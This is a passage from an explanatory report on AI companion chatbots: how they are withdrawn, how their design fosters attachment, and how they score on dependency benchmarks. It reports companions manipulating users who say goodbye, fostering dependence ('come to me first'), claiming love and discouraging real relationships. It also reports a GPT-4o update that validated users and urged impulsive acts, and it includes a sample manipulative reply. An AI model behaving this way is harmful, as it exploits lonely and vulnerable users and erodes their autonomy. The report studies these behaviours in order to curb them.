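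Lasting benefits are also undocumented. A teenager who lost sleep talking to a character might sleep better a month after the character is withdrawn, or might stay up using a different app. People who were miserable in the first week could still be better off a year later, as often happens after a breakup.

Character.AI's age cut-off makes it possible to study how losing a companion affects users. People who were 17 in November 2025 lost open-ended chat, while those who had just turned 18 kept it, though the two groups were otherwise very similar. Comparing their sleep, loneliness and use of other companions a year later would be far more informative than another analysis of forum posts, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

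### What a careful withdrawal needs

Companies seldom prepare users for these changes. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues found, only ten came with adequate notice and eight with any practical help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) attributes this to a lack of established norms for human–AI relationships, which leaves companies with few obligations to plan for a product's end.

| Measure | Example | Evidence |
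|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The companion app Soulmate gave about a week | Less feeling of loss in one experiment, mixed results on Reddit |
| Tapering | Character.AI's daily limit for teenagers | No comparison with a sudden stop |
| Export of conversations | Inflection's chatbot Pi | No separate test |
| Return to the old version | Replika | Less mourning in an imagined scenario |
| A planned farewell | Prototype screens by Poonsiriwong and colleagues | No test with users |
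| A route to human help | Moderators' links to suicide hotlines | No separate test |

Advance notice has the most direct support. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended felt less loss than those whose conversation stopped suddenly. The difference was greatest among those who were most attached. On Reddit, users who had no notice showed no clear difference in their immediate reaction, but their signs of depression grew faster over the following two weeks. Losing a conversation in an experiment is very different from losing a partner of two years. Users given a week's notice may have time to say goodbye, but they are unlikely to find a therapist in that time.

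Tapering access would give users time to build other routines and would help the provider see who was struggling. It could also give users time to switch to a less careful provider. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study built their own version of the platform with an AI coding tool rather than wait for access to return.

Exported conversations are a useful record, but they don't restore the relationship. Another user said that a character recreated on a different service would not feel like the same companion. For someone who keeps trying to repair the relationship, the record could prolong the loss. A provider should therefore state plainly whether the change is permanent, and not hint at a return it doesn't intend to allow.

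One prototype by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is a companion that proposes an ending and reminds the user what they have practised together. This might comfort many people, but a companion that announces its own end could be dangerous for a user who already wants to die and join it. It would be safer for the provider, rather than the companion, to explain the change.

Human help has to be available when the user needs it. Some of the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study valued chatbots because they didn't have to wait for an appointment or a parent's permission. A link to a clinic with a long waiting list would not replace that immediate access, but a text line staffed at night might. The provider should also keep its crisis protocol running until the last conversation ends.

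Some companion behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or sexualising a child, is too dangerous to phase out. The provider should stop it immediately, or close the whole service at once if it can't. If the provider can stop the behaviour without closing the service, the rest of the relationship could end more slowly.

### Whether distress should protect a harmful product

Critics can object that this concern for users would make it impossible to restrict any harmful companion. The more users depended on a companion, the more they would suffer without it, so a company could avoid restriction by making its users as dependent as possible.

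Users' grief is not enough reason to keep a harmful companion available. People also grieve when they leave bad relationships, and the harm from keeping a companion may continue for years. Suppose an app seriously harms 20 people a year, and withdrawing it suddenly would seriously harm 30 people once. After 18 months, keeping the app would have harmed as many people as withdrawing it, and the number would keep rising. If a careful withdrawal harmed only 10 people, keeping the app would match that harm after six months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how preparing users properly strengthens the case for restricting a harmful product.

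A regulator can also treat new and existing users differently. Someone who has never used a companion won't grieve for it, so a provider can close an app to newcomers at once and withdraw it gradually from existing users. Replika similarly let only people who had joined before February 2023 restore the old version that year. If a product is dangerous, any exemption for existing users should have an end date.

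Users would still suffer some of these losses if companions were left unrestricted, since commercial or organisational decisions contributed to 11 of the 30 disruptions. The company behind Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed. It released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. Most companies would struggle to do even that after running out of money, so a legislature that wants careful withdrawals should require providers to plan and fund them before launch.

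## How companion models should be designed under norms and under law

When a companion chatbot shuts down, users are hurt less if they never came to depend on it, and its design partly determines whether they do. Researchers have begun to measure this effect by randomly assigning people to versions of a chatbot that differ in how strongly they encourage a relationship.

### How strongly a model seeks a relationship

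In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model wrote, producing five versions on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (strongly relationship-seeking), with the unaltered model at 0.

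In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also decided at random whether each person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a relationship-seeking version reported more sadness when each week's conversations ended (6 points) and finished the month more interested in having an AI companion in future (also 6 points). Their emotional and social health did not differ detectably from that of people with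 a cold version, and the estimate for emotional health was precise enough to make an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely.

Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5, though Kirk and colleagues tested only five settings, so the true peak could lie somewhat to either side. The most eager version put people off, so a rule that removed only the most extravagant displays of affection could make a companion harder to give up. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models, and the median among those released in 2025 was about 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the peak.

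About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a signal of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and a trend in ratings is far less serious than a dependence that disrupts someone's life. The participants were also ordinary adults, few of whom had used a dedicated companion.

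People who already have AI companions may bond even with a generic chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. Making a companion less warm can reduce its appeal, but users also bring their own expectations to it.

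### What companions say when users leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each app, in which a language model playing the user exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional tactics to delay the user's exit: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, used none. Each user was new, so a long history of role-play can't explain these replies, but on some apps the people who created the characters may have written them to be clingy.

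The team then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time in seconds | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
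|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it.

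Hinting at a secret when users said goodbye kept them longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit. Customers may therefore tolerate this tactic even if they punish companies whose companions beg users to stay. Public disapproval does little to restrain a tactic that people don't mind, so a law or an outside test would be more useful here. The extra time was under two minutes on average, and the participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot. Nobody has shown how a year of such farewells affects someone who loves their companion.

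### From traits to harms

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by the computer scientist W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, links each trait to possible causes, such as training a model to maximise engagement, and possible harms, such as lost friendships. A companion counts as harmful if its user is worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion that comforts someone can still harm them if a better version would have given the same comfort without expressing jealousy.

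Knox and colleagues analyse four traits in detail and mention fourteen others. Most of the links they propose are hypotheses drawn from incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, so the table compares four of them with the evidence.

| Trait | Possible cause | Suspected harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress when the user leaves | Training or design for engagement | Less freedom to leave, fewer friendships | Experiments show longer chats, but did not measure friendships |
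| Apparent fear or suffering | Making the character believable | Guilt, and sacrifices to protect the companion | People more often left a robot on when it objected to being turned off |
| Constant agreement | Training on users' approval | False beliefs, less tolerance of disagreement | Short experiments on persuasion and trust |
| No natural end to the relationship | Revenue from continued use | Difficulty in letting go | Users' own accounts |

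### Claims of feeling and flattery

The trials by Kirk and colleagues give some reason to limit companion models' claims to have feelings. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants believed about 5 points more strongly, on a 100-point scale, that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. But the steering changed humour, self-disclosure and simulated emotion together, so the result can't show what banning only those claims would achieve.

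TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* reports that OpenAI wants models that seem kind but not sentient, and objects that many people are already forming emotional bonds with AI. The aim is still a useful default, since a companion can be kind without claiming to suffer. Whether an adult should be able to choose a character that says "I love you" is a judgement about freedom and fiction. A reasonable compromise is to allow it in a role-play the adult has set up, but have the companion step out of character when the user sincerely asks whether the love is real.

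Flattery needs a different test from warmth, because a companion can stay friendly while telling someone they are wrong. Knox and colleagues distinguish a companion that always agrees with the user from one that always likes the user. They think constant friendliness may also do harm, by making ordinary friends seem difficult, but this is speculation. There is better evidence that agreement can do harm. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A tester can check for the same fault by describing one quarrel twice, once from each side, and seeing whether the companion supports whoever is telling the story. This is easier to judge than whether a companion gives too many compliments.

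### Memory and unprompted messages

Turning off memory may do less to prevent attachment than legislators expect. Participants in the British trial readily noticed when the model remembered them, but memory mostly made no difference to the outcomes. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personal even to people whose chatbot had no memory. The trial covered a month of short chats, so it can't show the effect of years of shared history. It also included no children, and California and New York will restrict memory in children's companions.

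Memory can also help protect users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A companion that has no record of last night's talk of suicide can't take it into account tonight. Privacy is a stronger reason than attachment to let adults see, correct and delete what a companion remembers. It is hard to decide whether a provider should keep warning signs after a user has deleted everything else, but users should know whether it does before they confide in a companion.

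Nobody appears to have run a trial that switches a companion's unprompted messages on for some users and off for others. Knox and colleagues suspect that frequent anxious messages deepen dependence, which is plausible given how well hints work when users say goodbye. Until someone tests this, a cautious provider could leave such messages off until the user asks for them, and let the user choose the times. A housebound man could then request a daily message at nine, but the software wouldn't message him just because he hadn't opened the app for a few days.

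### Endings and exclusivity

The evidence on design is strongest for goodbyes. A companion should answer a goodbye with a short farewell, without asking a question or mentioning anything left unsaid, and then stop. But it shouldn't be cold. In the British trial, 15.8% of people who chose to say a final goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

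Designing an end to the whole relationship is far more speculative. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion might grow more independent over time or reach the end of its story, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets did when they found a partner and moved away. This might spare users the guilt of deleting a companion. But an adult who is content with a companion has not asked for it to leave, and a provider that imposes an ending needs to take as much care as it would when withdrawing a companion for any other reason. Letting users choose whether the relationship ends avoids this problem.

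Some chatbots have been alarmingly possessive. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he and his wife didn't love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot. Some Replika users have described companions that discouraged them from dating. No trial has measured whether a jealous companion makes people see their friends less, but it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify the risk. The decision is harder when an adult picks a possessive character for a story. The provider could let that character be jealous of a rival in the story but not of real people in the user's life, such as a sister.

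### Encouraging human contact and responding to distress

Human contact may relieve loneliness better than an AI companion does, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes one study in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and better than writing a journal or watching YouTube. In another, texting a fellow participant daily reduced loneliness more than texting a companion daily, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

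Neither result shows that people will see their friends more if a companion tells them to. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says its models should support and respect users' real-world relationships, which is a sensible minimum. Beyond that, specific suggestions are probably better than general ones. A companion that knows a woman's brother calls on Sundays can ask on Monday how the call went. If it tells her every night to make friends, she may feel judged or stop reading.

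Talking to a chatbot about feelings is not the same as treatment. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics (by about 9 points) and had marginally worse emotional health at the end. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that this health difference arose because political talk helped a little, rather than because personal talk did harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

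Developers could respond by telling models to discourage attachment altogether. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an instruction that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, should not let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. One reader objected that this would be especially hard on users with no other relationships. The objection is a good reason to judge how a model replies as well as what the reply is meant to achieve. A companion can listen to a miserable person without claiming to be the only one who understands. If the person may be in danger, the crisis protocol comes before every other design choice, although how soon to interrupt an ambiguous conversation remains a clinical judgement.

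### When a lonely user says goodnight

Suppose a man who lives alone talks to his AI companion for four hours a day. He spends one evening describing his tomatoes, and his sister is due to call the next day. At midnight he says goodnight and asks whether the companion will miss him.

A poor reply would be: "Of course I'll miss you. It's so lonely here when you go. Before you sleep, there's something I've been wanting to tell you." Here the companion claims a feeling, makes him responsible for its loneliness, and gives him a reason to stay up. The reply's last sentence is probably the one that would best keep him awake and the one he is least likely to resent.

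A better reply would be: "I don't miss people between chats, so you needn't worry about me. The tomatoes sound splendid, and your sister might like to hear about them tomorrow. Sleep well." This answers his question truthfully, relieves him of any duty to return, mentions a real person in his life without lecturing him, and ends the conversation.

Even careful designers can get a companion's wording wrong. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion might say "It gives me calm to know that you're strengthening your other relationships." The message is generous, but in it the companion claims a feeling and makes the user's friendships a way of soothing the companion.

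The good reply doesn't mention the four hours, because he is already leaving and midnight is a bad time to tell someone he talks to a machine too much. The companion could raise it the next afternoon by asking whether he is happy with how much time he spends talking to it and offering to set a limit. Flatly stating that it is an AI without feelings and then giving a helpline number would also be truthful, but it would treat an ordinary question as a sign that he is unwell.

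If he had said earlier that nobody would notice if he were gone, "Will you miss me?" might be an indirect mention of suicide. The companion should then ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and follow the crisis protocol, even though this prolongs the conversation. No trial has compared these replies, so the preference for the good reply is based on the farewell experiments and a judgement about honesty.

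### Developers' rules and how models score

OpenAI's published rules would exclude the poor reply. According to the GPT-6 Astra report, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. OpenAI also built its stricter rules for teenagers into the model's training, and the model scored better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance for teenagers. Such tests check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, as OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* explains, so a dull or clumsy reply can still pass.

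Outside researchers have built their own tests. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 prompts to four models and found that replies encouraging companionship were much more common than replies setting boundaries. Each prompt received only one reply, though.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations. They had a language model play four adults, including a 58-year-old widower. Each conversation began with ordinary requests. In some, the adult then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people, for up to 12 exchanges. A second language model graded each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). The table gives averages over 800 conversations, including some without this escalation.

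| Model | Accepts being treated as a person | Returns affection | Encourages dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
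| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than scale. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available. The ranking is more reliable than the scores. A Claude model both played the users and graded the replies, which might have favoured Claude, but a GPT model that graded the same conversations produced almost the same order. The gap was much smaller under GPT's grading, with the highest score 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times under Claude's.

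All eight models were available by April 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or other newer models. They don't cover dedicated companion apps either, where the provider may instruct the model to behave in the ways that the test penalises. A model can do badly on this test and still be good company. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a benchmark of emotional companionship, three of four human raters ranked a Gemini model first.

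### Designing for a legal duty

A provider that faces fines needs limits it can test before release. Limits on how a companion handles goodbyes can be tested well because people agree in their judgments, and the two coders who read the 1,200 farewells gave nearly identical verdicts. Encouragement of dependence is harder to judge. Singh and colleagues' two AI graders reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, so a company could pass or fail a legal limit depending on which grader the regulator chose.

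Tests of companion models also need enough simulated goodbyes to detect rare failures. If a companion handles n goodbyes without a manipulative reply, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Flourish had no failures in 200 goodbyes, so its rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show a rate below 1%, a provider would need about 300 goodbyes without a failure. Even at 1%, a user who said goodnight every night would get a manipulative reply three or four times a year on average.

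The provider also needs to vary the model's behaviour by age, and to use the child's version by default for users of unknown age wherever the law requires it. It must test each version separately. None of the simulated users in CoMPASS were children, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a 13-year-old.

The provider should log each model version, the instructions given to characters, the test results and the reasons for any change, so that an investigator can find out which version of a companion spoke to a user at a given time. It doesn't need to keep every conversation, and a permanent archive of intimate chats would create a new danger. After a serious incident, it may need to preserve the relevant messages.

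### Designing where norms do the work

When a provider has no legal duty, outsiders need to know what it has promised. OpenAI publishes its rules for models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how models should behave, but the *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect it. A published standard is useful mainly because critics can test the product against it.

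Outsiders can test companion models at low cost. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a set of 100 prompts covering risks such as excessive attachment, manipulation and isolation. Because a company could train its model to pass prompts it has seen, testers should keep some of theirs secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* distinguishes tests on conversations close to the worst case from measurements of live use, which only the provider can make. If companies were expected to publish both, the public would learn more than from either alone.

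Settings give adults control over a companion, but some also deepen the bond. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 American adults chat with a companion for ten minutes. Those who designed its picture felt more rapport with it. People were less satisfied when the chatbot secretly adjusted its style to match theirs than when its style stayed the same. Visible choices therefore seem to satisfy users more than hidden adjustments, but providers can't count letting users design a companion's picture as a safeguard.

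Protective settings should help people keep to decisions they made at a calmer moment. A user may want to keep chatting but also want to cut down, and Knox and colleagues compare this to a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A man could set a two-hour limit in the morning, and the app could make him wait until the next day to raise it. The delay would stop him from raising the limit in the middle of a late-night conversation, while leaving him free to change it later.

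### Features worth having in both settings

Some features are worth building whether or not a law requires them.

| Feature | How a law can support it | How norms can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A short farewell with no plea or hint | A failure limit that the provider must test | Testers publish each app's rate |
| No claim to need or suffer without the user | A firm rule for children | A default that adults can change for fiction |
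| No discouragement of real relationships | A ban at every age | Published rules and tests with simulated users |
| Controls over memory, messages and time | Protective defaults for children | Visible settings for adults |
| A crisis protocol that considers earlier messages | Minimum steps and records | Clinicians help to write and review replies |

The easiest place to start is with how companions respond when users say goodbye. A small provider can change its characters' instructions and run 300 simulated goodbyes before each release, and the companions can still be affectionate.
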